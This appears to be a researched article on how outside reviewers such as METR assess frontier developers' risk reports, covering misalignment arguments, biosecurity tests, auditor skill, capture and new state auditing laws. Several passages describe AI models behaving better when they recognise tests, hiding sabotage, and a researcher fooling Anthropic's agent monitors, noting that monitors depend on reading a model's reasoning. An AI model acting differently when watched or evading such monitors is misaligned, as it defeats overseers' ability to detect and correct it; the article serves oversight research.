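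The later steps had gaps too. METR pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research without replacing every researcher, for example by writing all the code, running all the experiments and analysing the results while people only chose the direction. Even a perfect survey about replacing researchers would not have ruled this out. METR also wanted an explicit argument for treating AI research as an early indicator. It thought the assumption was probably correct, but lacked the expertise to check it for fields such as biology.

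### Agreeing with the conclusion for other reasons

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, though it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible report that the model had substantially automated a dangerous field of science. Anthropic's private information, including examples of the model's mistakes, also helped, but METR did not think it was enough without the outside evidence.

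METR gives separate ratings for the information, the reasoning and its agreement with each claim in Anthropic's report. For instance, it agreed with the final claim but rated the reasoning behind it as having significant issues. Separate ratings make readers less likely to mistake METR's agreement about the risk for an endorsement of the report.

The severity ratings are harder to interpret because METR calls an issue "critical" only if it is likely to affect the report's key conclusion. A reviewer who already believes the conclusion for other reasons will hardly ever find a critical issue, however bad the argument is. METR acknowledges that without the outside evidence it would have asked Anthropic for much more information, and would have rated some issues critical if Anthropic had not supplied enough. An assessor could avoid this problem by first rating the argument on the developer's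 evidence alone, then stating how much outside evidence changes the verdict.

Evidence from months of public use is also unavailable when a company decides whether to release a model. By the time the review came out, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

A lack of bad news is stronger evidence against some dangers than others. Many customers would notice a model that could do a scientist's whole job, and some would talk about it, but successful sabotage would be much harder for them to notice. In March, METR had also taken some reassurance about sabotage from weeks of public use without major incidents or dramatic new abilities. That is reasonable evidence against clumsy sabotage and large hidden abilities, but weak evidence against sabotage by a model that is good at hiding it.

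METR started the review on March 6 and sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on March 25. By April 27, METR expected Anthropic to correct the miscounted answer and to specify that the survey asked about "modest" improvements to the software around the model. METR wrote a second version of its review that assumed both changes and published it with the original. The corrections would make Anthropic's report more accurate but would not strengthen its evidence, which METR still called inadequate in the second version.

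### The misalignment argument of August 2026

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) sets out its misalignment argument more formally, as eight numbered claims. One is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere and that Anthropic has not noticed. Anthropic supports this claim with four lines of evidence. It judges such misalignment "unlikely" based on either experience with earlier models or the assessment of the new ones alone, and "somewhat unlikely" based on either experiments with deliberately harmful training or a study of the training it actually used.

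None of the four arguments is enough on its own to support "very unlikely", so the claim depends on the arguments not sharing a weakness. Two of them might share one. If both older and newer models behave better when they recognise a test, experience with the older models and the assessment of the newer ones could be wrong in the same way. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. METR had raised a similar concern in October 2025 and again in March.

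METR's review of this section appeared in October. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they were agreeing with the argument as Anthropic presented it. They checked the underlying facts much less than the 2025 review did, which found a wrong answer about training.

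Anthropic had raised its own rating from "very low" to "low" after incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but raised the rating to reflect uncertainty. This seems sensible, because when models do things that an argument gave no reason to expect, the company should trust the argument less, even if it cannot yet identify the faulty step.

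Anthropic also had a copy of its model Mythos 5 review the draft. The model could read internal messages, documents and code, and took 24 minutes. Its review called the section candid and largely faithful, but found one part "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also noted that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and that Anthropic had completely redacted an informative incident when it could have described it in outline. The Next Web reports that Anthropic called these criticisms fair and published without fully addressing them.

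This review is not independent, because the model was assessing a report about itself and related models, as the review states at the start. Its criticisms are still useful because they identify specific records that a human assessor could ask to see.

### How a low risk can cross a warning threshold

In November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. These findings are compatible because the threshold concerns how fast AI is improving, not how likely a catastrophe is.

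According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects capabilities improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The speedup must also plausibly come from AI doing the research, not just from growth in computing power or other inputs.

Faster progress would result in a catastrophe only if models also became capable of causing one, something led them or their users to do it, and the controls failed. A company puts a warning threshold early in this sequence, before the risk is high, so that it has time to act.

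As an invented example, suppose an assessor thinks there is an even chance that progress has doubled, and puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at one in 1,000 if it has and one in 10,000 if it has not. The overall chance is (0.5 × 0.001) + (0.5 × 0.0001), or about one in 1,800. Learning that progress had doubled would raise this only to one in 1,000. An assessor who considers even one in 1,000 low can therefore be confident in a rating of low risk without knowing whether the models have crossed the threshold.

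METR had good reason to call the crossing plausible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that its companion assessment found that progress had roughly doubled, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, and that AI probably caused most of the increase. The threshold of two is well within that range. However, the estimate covers progress up to October, and the figure for July may have been lower.

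Outsiders would have struggled to notice the acceleration on their own, because it becomes clear only when the data include models that Anthropic had kept for internal use. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump with Mythos.

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version, thinks Anthropic has now crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that month that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

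Anthropic could reasonably have treated a plausible crossing of the threshold as a real one, because a false alarm would probably have meant extra work, while missing a real crossing could have lost it the time the threshold was meant to provide. In February it had accepted that its risk reports would have to become more comprehensive if it became less confident that Opus 4.6 could not automate research. METR agreed with that rule in its May review, and by the autumn Anthropic clearly had less reason to be confident about its newer models.

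### Chemical and biological weapons

None of METR's five reviews covers Anthropic's arguments about chemical and biological weapons, although Anthropic later had to correct its February rating on that subject. The Next Web reports that the gap in Anthropic's classifier affected a platform on which about 50,000 contractors had about 133 million exchanges with its models. The February report had not considered that platform as a source of risk.

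When Anthropic searched the exchanges afterwards, it found 1,197 that looked high-risk. All but 62 came from its own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the models. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. But Anthropic concluded that other undiscovered problems of the same kind were now more likely.

Anthropic has also changed its threshold for new kinds of weapon, from AI that could "significantly help" people who want to build one to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Its models would arguably have met the old threshold. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's August report acknowledges that the models may give such people significant help, but concludes that they do not meet the new threshold.

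Anthropic later concluded that another model, Claude Mythos 5.1, was also below the new threshold. The company already treated the model as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, so the remaining question was whether it could replace rare expertise in designing new ones. Outside critics who reviewed the public evidence agreed that it probably could not, but thought the evidence relied too much on the opinions of a few people. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in these tests, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons.

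The critics also questioned an automated test that had humans and the model predict and design RNA sequences. They estimated that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources. Anthropic told the humans to spend no more than two to three hours on the test, and gave the model two hours of tool use, a specialised processor and one million tokens. The critics put a suitable scientist's pay at $150 to $250 an hour, while a million tokens cost about $50 at a related model's price.

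Pay and token prices alone would give a ratio of between six and fifteen, so the critics presumably allowed for the model's processor as well. Whatever the exact ratio, the difference in cost shows that Anthropic may not have found the most the model could do, though it does not prove that the model would have done better with a larger budget. The critics suggest increasing the budget and reporting how the score changes.

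The critics' most serious concern was the lack of outside review. Anthropic had given outsiders a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 to assess other dangers, such as what the model might do on its own, but disclosed no such assessment for chemical and biological weapons. The critics thought an outsider could at least examine the private data behind Anthropic's conclusion, as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio had done for a recent risk report. Outside review is especially useful here because a reader cannot reproduce three experts' judgements from a summary.

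### What persuaded METR

METR gave the most weight to evidence that did not depend on Anthropic's opinion of its models, such as METR's own measurements and the public's experience. It also changed its mind when Anthropic supplied specific facts, including embarrassing ones.

Arguments that a new model resembles an older one were much less persuasive. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to Opus 4.5 in training and capability that it was very unlikely to have acquired dangerous goals. METR reviewed private details of the changes and its own test results, and concluded that the models differed too much for Opus 4.5's behaviour to give strong assurance about Opus 4.6. It wanted experiments showing that changes of similar size had left models' behaviour about the same.

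METR also rejected evidence that concerned a different question. Anthropic had cited how easily people could trick Opus 4 into ignoring its instructions as a sign that the model could not carry out complex plans. METR thought this was barely evidence, because a model that is easy to trick can still be capable. It gave similarly little weight to the fact that human and AI investigators had detected bad behaviour that Anthropic had deliberately trained into test models. That behaviour was common, surprising and easy to trigger, so finding it was little evidence that they would find something rare or subtle.

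Testing a control revealed more than reading about it. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents for severe misbehaviour. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but they would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that current models would find the monitors very hard to defeat, because the monitors can read a model's reasoning. That conclusion will need to be reconsidered if models learn to plan without writing their plans down.

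### One developer and one reviewer

Most public reviews of developers' risk reports involve one developer, Anthropic, and one reviewer, METR. METR has also worked with OpenAI, but mostly by testing models itself. It evaluated GPT-5 before release in 2025, and METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) notes that OpenAI's answers to an assurance checklist increased METR's confidence in the results. It later evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. In both evaluations, and in its assessment of four companies in early 2026, METR reached its own conclusions rather than judging a developer's written argument.

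The closest equivalent for another developer is Barrett and colleagues' review of Google DeepMind's safety case, which concluded that the company had not justified its claim. METR judged Anthropic more favorably, perhaps because it could ask questions and resolve many of its doubts. Working closely with the company may also have made METR more sympathetic. There are too few reviews to tell how much each factor contributed.

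Much of the difference also comes from the reviewers answering different questions. Barrett and colleagues judged whether the argument established its conclusion, while METR also judged whether the conclusion was true. METR's May review was nearly as negative as theirs on the first question.

The sample is also unusual because Anthropic chose to invite these reviews, and both sides thought the risk was low every time. METR has never concluded in a published review that a company's risk was much higher than the company claimed, so nobody has yet seen how a developer with the power to block publication would respond to such a conclusion.

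## Whether the assessor's skill changes the result

METR's staff found the faults in Anthropic's survey of 16 employees, but they did not know enough biology to check whether progress in AI research gives early warning of progress in that field. Few people could have done both, because an assessor needs to understand the hazard, the technology, safety arguments and audit practice, which people usually learn in different careers.

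A virologist knows which step of making a pathogen defeats most novices, and a machine-learning engineer knows why a test might understate what a model can do. A safety engineer notices when a claim about a filter does not follow from the evidence. An auditor knows how to draw a sample and how to spot minutes written after the meeting. A virologist reviewing logs alone might accept whichever ones the developer handed over, and an auditor alone might sample them correctly but not recognise the dangerous entries.

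*Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development*, a September 2026 article by Krywko, quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo wants the audit team to include a counterpart for every role on the development team, because auditors cannot audit a role that none of them understands. He also says auditors need access to people more than to documents, since a million documents can be as useless as none.

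An assessor could choose team members whose experience fits the developer's argument, since most assessments probably don't need to match every role. If a safety case depends on a filter and on identity checks, the team needs someone who has built filters and someone who has investigated fraud. Even such a team is hard to assemble, because AI developers often want to hire the same people.

### Evidence from factory audits

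No study described so far measures how much an auditor's skill changes the result of an AI audit, but a large study of factory audits comes fairly close. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One auditing company carried out the audits between 2004 and 2009 to check whether suppliers followed their corporate customers' codes of conduct. The auditors recorded "violation" or "no violation" for each item on a fixed list, such as blocked exits and unpaid minimum wages, and found 6.5 violations on average.

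Short and colleagues compared different audits of the same factory, so lasting differences in factory quality could not explain the results. The company also told them it assigned auditors based on language, availability and the need for a qualified leader.

| Difference in the audit team | Change in violations reported |
|---|---|
| Best-trained member has taken nine of the company's courses, not two | About 1 more |
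| Men and women, not only men | Nearly 0.5 more |
| Only women, not only men | 0.35 more |
| At least one member has audited the factory before | 0.3 fewer |
| At least one member has a graduate degree | No clear difference |

Experience helped too, but each extra year helped less than the one before. Based on the study's rounded coefficients, a team whose longest-serving member had been at the company for five years would report roughly 20% more violations than if that member had been there for one. The benefit would stop growing at around nine years.

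The useful training taught auditors specific skills, including how to interpret national labour laws and detect a doctored payroll. Managers also told the researchers that experienced auditors can detect child labour even when no children are present during the visit. An equivalent skill for AI auditors might be recognising when failed runs are missing from a test log. A general qualification may be a poor substitute for such skills, although only 13% of the teams had a member with a master's degree, and most of those degrees may have had little to do with auditing.

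The differences between all-male teams and the others may have come partly from how openly people spoke to the auditors. Interviewees said that female workers were more open with female auditors, while some male managers found it difficult to open up to women. An AI assessor who relies on interviews could have a similar problem if engineers speak freely only to other engineers.

These effects are modest, and a reported violation is not always real or important. Nobody knew how many violations each factory really had, so a team that reported more might have been more observant or just fussier. But missing even one violation can matter a great deal. In 2012, auditors certified that a factory in Pakistan met a respected labour standard. Weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows.

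The finding about returning auditors is harder to apply to AI. An entirely new team each year might notice problems that returning auditors have grown used to, but METR's staff needed weeks inside Anthropic to understand its systems. If the effect is no larger in AI, keeping that knowledge would be worth a 4% drop in violations found. A developer could also pay for a second, smaller team that has never worked there.

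### What experts can and cannot judge

Factory auditors look for things that already exist, such as a locked exit, but AI assessors also have to judge the risk of catastrophes that have not happened, where experience helps much less. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, reviewed research on whether experts estimate the risk of major accidents better than other people. They concluded that expert judgement plausibly deserves extra weight, but only on well-understood, local causes and effects.

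An engineer can predict how a loaded bridge will behave because a few physical laws govern it. Climate scientists can predict how a given rate of emissions will affect temperature, but that does not make them good at predicting how governments will respond. When assessing an AI model, a chemist can judge whether its instructions would work in a laboratory but has no special knowledge of how many groups will attempt an attack next year, and the developer's risk estimate may depend just as much on that number.

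People get better at a task when they find out how often they were wrong. Someone who estimates the chance of a rare catastrophe may never find out, so long experience may not improve the estimates. Experts may also be more confident than lay people without being more accurate. In one experiment, insurance underwriters were only slightly better than lay people at judging some risks of death, even though they regularly worked with such figures.

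On this evidence, nobody has shown that experts judge the risk of rare accidents accurately, but they may still do so. Rae and Alexander cite a review of eight studies comparing experts with lay people, none of which measured whether the experts' risk estimates were right. Whether or not experts are accurate, a specialist's title is not enough for an assessor to accept a probability. The specialist should also explain the mechanism behind the estimate.

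Asking several experts helps, but averaging their estimates cannot remove a mistake they all share. Suppose the true chance that an attacker gets past a filter is 5%, and two experts guess 2% and 10%. Their guesses are wrong by four points on average, but the average of their guesses, 6%, is wrong by only one. If they instead guess 1% and 3%, the average is 2%, which is wrong by three points. That is no better than picking one of the two guesses at random. Rae and Alexander found no evidence that more complicated ways of combining experts' opinions beat a simple average, and they warn that complexity can make a weak estimate look stronger.

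If two biologists examine the same results and disagree about whether a novice could follow a model's instructions, the assessor should report both views, because a single averaged figure would hide how uncertain the answer is.

Catastrophes are too rare to give AI assessors feedback on their judgement, but tests could provide some. A regulator could give each team a safety case with ten planted flaws, some in the argument and some in the logs, and count how many the team finds and how many sound passages it wrongly criticises. A good score would be better evidence of skill than the team's employment history, though it would not show that the team can predict a catastrophe.

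### Licences, registers and accreditation

A developer's customers can seldom test an auditor themselves, so they rely on others to do it. An accreditation body assesses the firms that issue certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI. ISO (2025) describes a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, which sets out what those firms must do beyond the general rules for certifying management systems. ISO's contents list for the standard includes clauses on general and specific technical competence, how staff demonstrate their knowledge and experience, and the use of outside experts. The standard also has binding rules on how long an audit should take, which matter because a competent auditor with too little time may do no better than an incompetent one.

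BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) explains that certifiers' staff need specific competence criteria because the market is new. However, the standard covers people who audit management systems. Someone could meet its requirements without being able to judge whether a filter would stop a capable biologist.

Illinois lawmakers amended their bill within about a week after Senator John Curran remarked that his next-door neighbour could act as an auditor. According to Schweikert, the amendments drew on requests from the state's emergency management agency, the non-profit Secure AI, Senate Republicans and Anthropic, one of the companies that will need an auditor. The resulting competence clause excludes most ordinary people, but it tests auditors more on whom they have hired than on what those people can find.

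California passed two laws on September 9, 2026, that deal directly with auditors. One of them, SB 813, lets the state designate "independent verification organizations" with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. In *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls it the first framework of its kind in the nation. By January 1, 2028, the Government Operations Agency must publish designation criteria that cover at least technical staff, methods of risk assessment and independence, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Applicants must submit the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency must also set procedures for suspending an organisation, for instance over misleading audit reports or lapses in cybersecurity.

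The law does not require any developer to hire one of these organisations. An earlier draft would have created a state commission to write minimum and advanced standards for assessing AI systems, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Under the final version, the agency convenes working groups that must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Those engineers know the technology best, but they may prefer criteria that their employers' usual auditors can meet.

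Under the other law, AB 1405, auditors must register with the state from January 1, 2029 before they sell or conduct the audits it covers in California, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). They must also pay a fee, give the state information about themselves and display a registration number in their advertising. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the state can remove offenders from the register. Licensed accountants who register can be exempt from some of the reporting and independence rules, partly because their own licensing board investigates complaints against them. However, that board may struggle to judge whether an accountant understood a biosecurity test.

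A register makes it easier to find and exclude dishonest auditors than unskilled ones. Someone has to notice bad work before complaining about it, and when most of the evidence is confidential, often only the developer and its auditor can notice it.

Virginia has not gone as far. Its HB 797 told a state commission to study the licensing of AI auditors and recommend legislation that lawmakers could consider in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition campaigns for such laws and advised on some of them.

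The first auditors in Illinois will probably start work before any state has judged their competence. Illinois developers will need their first audits from January 1, 2028, the same day that California's criteria for skilled auditors are due and a year before California's register becomes compulsory.

### What inspectors find when they check auditors

Financial auditors have exams, licences and established standards, but inspectors still find serious gaps in their work. Each year the PCAOB re-examines a selection of finished audits of listed companies. Its most serious published finding is that an auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence to support it. Across all the firms it inspected, the PCAOB made this finding in 46% of the audits it reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024, according to its *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025).

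*Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports the following rates for the six largest firms.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

The inspectors choose most audits because they look risky, so these percentages probably overstate how common the problem is. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents auditors, says that only one of the 312 audits inspected in 2025 led a company to correct its accounts. An auditor can do too little work and still sign a correct opinion, because most companies' accounts are roughly right before the audit. An AI auditor could likewise approve a dozen safe models without adequate evidence, and nobody would notice until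 it approved an unsafe one.

The combined rate for the four largest firms fell from 20% to 8% in a year, but even this improvement is open to doubt. EY credits its own result to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) puts the odds that chance alone caused the combined fall at one in 14,000, and calculates that earlier trends would have led to a rate of 14% to 17%. The article suggests that the inspectors may have become more lenient after the government replaced most of the board and cut its budget. It acknowledges that this is speculation, since the process is confidential, but the suspicion alone makes the figures less useful, which is why inspectors need skill and independence as much as auditors do.

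AI auditing has no comparable inspector yet. SB 813 does not require California's agency to repeat any part of a finished audit. It requires designated organisations to report annually on their methods and funding, but not on how often they were wrong. A state could start cheaply by paying a second team to redo the most important test from one audit each year.

### Keeping up with the models

An AI assessor's skills also go out of date quickly. According to Schweikert, Scott Wisor of Secure AI told Illinois lawmakers that model capabilities double every four months. The figure is imprecise because capability has no single unit, but a tester who learned the job on last year's models may well not know what to look for in this year's.

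A tester's apparent identity may also affect the result. In August 2026, the non-profit lab Transluce reported that frontier models behaved differently when its researchers kept the tasks the same and changed only who the user appeared to be. When the user appeared to work at an AI lab, the models' answers tended to be more cautious and their reasoning longer and more critical, though the effects were small on average. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones no longer do. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that the field does not really know how to solve this problem.

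An assessor can at least run the same test under several identities and compare the results. Chiodo would also sample the model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt objects that random samples of ordinary use cannot reveal new problems before they occur. Both are right, so an assessor needs samples of real use to check the tests, and deliberate tests to look for dangers that have not appeared in use. Few people have practised both, and there is no agreed standard yet for how much of each is enough.

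### AI models as reviewers

AI models could ease the shortage of assessors. A single model may combine some knowledge of virology and the PCAOB's rules with the ability to read code, and it can work through records that would take a human team months. Anthropic has already used its models to search for misuse and to review a risk report.

The Next Web reports that, in the search that followed the classifier gap, Claude Sonnet 5 screened what people had written in the contractors' 133 million exchanges and flagged whatever looked high-risk. The result depends on how many harmful exchanges the model missed, and checking the unflagged ones at random would reveal little. If people read 300 of them and found nothing harmful, they could be 95% confident only that fewer than 1% were harmful, which would still allow about 1.3 million harmful exchanges. People could learn more by hiding a few hundred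 harmful conversations among the real ones and counting how many the model flags.

The review of the August 2026 risk report required more judgement. Anthropic asked Mythos 5 whether the draft misrepresented, left out or unnecessarily redacted anything the company knew. The model criticised the draft and also disclosed that senior people had disagreed about whether to raise the misalignment rating. An outside assessor would want to know this, because it identifies an argument to investigate and people to interview. Anthropic said that two of the criticisms would have been worth addressing in more detail if there had been more time. The review took 24 minutes, so the company could have run it weeks earlier.

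The model's approval of the report deserves much less weight than its criticisms. Anthropic trained the reviewer, chose its question and controlled what it could read, and the report was about the reviewer and related models. A misaligned model would have a reason to call the report faithful. A well-behaved model might still share the blind spots of the models that helped produce the evidence, much as the 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini shared theirs. A company could also run the review ten times and publish only the most favorable version, so an assessor should ask for the output of every run and the exact instructions.

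Mythos 5 also answered an easier question than a human assessor usually has to. It checked whether the report matched the company's records, which doesn't establish that the report's reasoning is sound. METR (2026), by contrast, reviewed part of Anthropic's February report to judge whether the argument supported its conclusion, and decided that it did not.

Using another company's model would reduce the conflict of interest, but the developer would have to give a competitor's model access to its secrets or run a downloadable model on its own computers. Models from different companies may still make similar mistakes. A human auditor should sign the report and check the most important findings, because a model can't lose a licence or be held to account in court. The CLS Blue Sky Blog article gives a small example, in which Claude calculated the odds about the inspection results and the writer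 checked the calculations. Such checking works well for statistics, but it is harder when the person signing doesn't understand the biology the model is explaining.

Anthropic could test its reviewer on a mistake it already knows about. In the February report, the company overlooked the contractor platform where the classifier was off, though the setting responsible was in its own systems. Anthropic could give that report and the records that existed at the time to a model that had not learned of the gap in training, and see whether it finds the problem. An outside team could try the same test, and the comparison would show whether the model, the people or both together notice what the company missed.

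## Who pays and who chooses the assessor

A skilled assessor may find a problem that the company missed and still understate it. Capture occurs when an assessor's judgement shifts towards the interests of the firm being assessed, and it seldom requires bribery. The developer usually chooses the assessor, decides what the assessor sees, and decides whether to invite them back, and each of these powers gives even an honest assessor a reason to be slightly more lenient.

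### How a judgement bends

Illinois will forbid fees that depend on an audit's result, but a developer there can still hire someone else the following year. If an auditor makes $400,000 a year in profit from one developer and expects to keep the work for five years, a harsh report puts $2 million at risk, even though this year's fee is fixed. Credit ratings provide some evidence that the prospect of future business can influence an assessor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

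An assessor who charges nothing can still depend on the developer for access. In a post about its early 2026 pilot with four developers, METR wrote that its work relies on "strong working relationships" with companies, and that this had influenced the terms of the pilot and smaller decisions during it. A reader commented on the post that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation, which seems right as long as evaluations are voluntary.

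Assessors and developers also hire from the same small group of people. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, used to work at OpenAI. An assessor who hopes to join a developer later may not want to embarrass it now, and one who has spent weeks in its office may come to like the staff. Even without such motives, people who learned the field together may share an assumption that neither side thinks to question.

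### Bias in people who are trying to be accurate

*Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (2010), by Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman, suggests that a conflict of interest can have a less visible effect, biasing what people believe as well as what they report. In their experiments, people read the same information about a company for sale, with some acting as auditors for the buyer and others for the seller. They also gave private estimates of the company's value, and the researchers paid them more for coming closer to the view of impartial experts. The private estimates still leaned towards the side each person represented, even though the participants had no reason to lie in private.

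Bazerman, Moore and George Loewenstein had earlier given 139 professional auditors five ambiguous accounting cases. Auditors who imagined the company had hired them were about 30% more likely to approve its accounts than those who imagined working for an outside party. Nobody had paid the auditors or threatened to replace them. But an imagined client can't sue, and the auditors had no reputation to protect, so the size of the effect in real audits may be quite different.

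These experiments matter for AI because much of the evidence is ambiguous. A reviewer choosing between "low" and "very low" can easily be biased without noticing. Telling the reviewer to be objective, or adding a conflict-of-interest statement to the report, would do little to correct a bias the reviewer can't see.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on the effects of changing these incentives comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons, measure pollutants in the air and water, and report to the factory and the state regulator.

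The system had respectable safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed a false report. But auditors and factories told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (roughly $200 to $300). Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost around 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. The regulator considered the reports useless and barely read them. The factories then sued unsuccessfully to abolish the audits because the regulator did nothing with them.

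Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years, 2009 and 2010. They studied 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A lottery placed 233 of them under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory could not refuse.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
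3. Engineering colleges measured the same pollutants again, at the same places, for a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would check. The typical re-check came ten days after the audit.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the re-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

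To see how honest ordinary audits were, the researchers also sent the colleges to some factories still audited under the old rules. The auditors weren't warned, and their pay didn't depend on the results. In those factories, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely put pollution below the legal limit. Many of these were just under the limit, where they looked less suspicious than very low readings would have.

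Under the new rules, false readings of this kind fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The auditors' figures were also higher by 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations, which closed 50% to 70% of the gap between audits and re-checks under the old rules. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

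About six months after the last audit visit, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the factories under the new rules, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest ones. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, so those had the most to fear from an accurate report. An Illinois developer has less to fear, since an unfavorable audit report carries no penalty by itself.

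Because the four parts were introduced together, the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. The new pay was also nearly double the old price, so auditors may have been honest partly because they had a better job to lose. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that accuracy pay helped by itself in the second year, but this evidence did not come from the lottery. They think the parts depend on one another. If factories still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency stays valuable and re-checks do less to deter leniency. If nobody re-checks, a factory can pay an assigned auditor on the side. If the pool pays auditors too little, they will skip the measurements no matter who assigns them to factories.

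Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply elsewhere, and an AI developer's risk estimates are harder to check than pollution readings. A second team can measure a pollutant's concentration again ten days later. An assessor could similarly rerun a developer's hacking test on the same version of the model, but nobody can measure afterwards whether the risk of a catastrophe was really "low". Gujarat's remedies are therefore better suited to falsified test results than to the unconscious bias that Moore and colleagues found.

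### Boeing's engineers and the 737 MAX

Aircraft certification in the United States shows what can happen when the manufacturer employs the assessors. The Federal Aviation Administration, the safety regulator, lets large manufacturers use some of their own engineers to approve parts of a design on its behalf. Boeing selected the engineers who did this work on the 737 MAX, paid their salaries and controlled their careers. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

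In both crashes, a program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a false reading from one sensor. Years earlier, in a simulator, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the program activated unexpectedly, and had judged the result catastrophic. A US House committee concluded in 2020 that some of the engineers meant to represent the FAA knew about this test, and that Boeing did not tell the FAA about it. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39% of respondents in this role said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% said they worried about what would happen if they reported it.

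Delegation was only one cause. Boeing made MCAS more powerful late in the design, and FAA staff did not understand the change. The committee also found cases where FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's technical experts, so a government assessor can be captured too. In response, Congress required the FAA to approve each engineer a manufacturer picks for this role, and banned companies from interfering with the engineers' work.

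Under the White House accord, each company promised an internal team to check its controls. These teams are the closest equivalent in AI to Boeing's engineers, and like them can see a great deal. An outside auditor who relies on such a team's findings should repeat some of its tests and ask its members privately whether anyone has pressured them. METR's staff inside Anthropic were in a better position than Boeing's engineers because they still worked for METR, so Anthropic could end their access but could not fire them.

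### Unpaid evaluators with editable summaries

METR is funded mainly by donations. It says it has taken no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations made or directed by staff of frontier developers. However, it uses a significant amount of free tokens from the companies, both for evaluations and for its own research and engineering. Losing them would presumably hurt its work, so it would be useful for METR to publish what they would have cost. Donors can also influence an evaluator's judgement. Some of METR's donors specialise in reducing catastrophic risks, which might tempt an evaluator to sound alarmed, although METR has so far agreed with each "low" or "very low" rating it reviewed.

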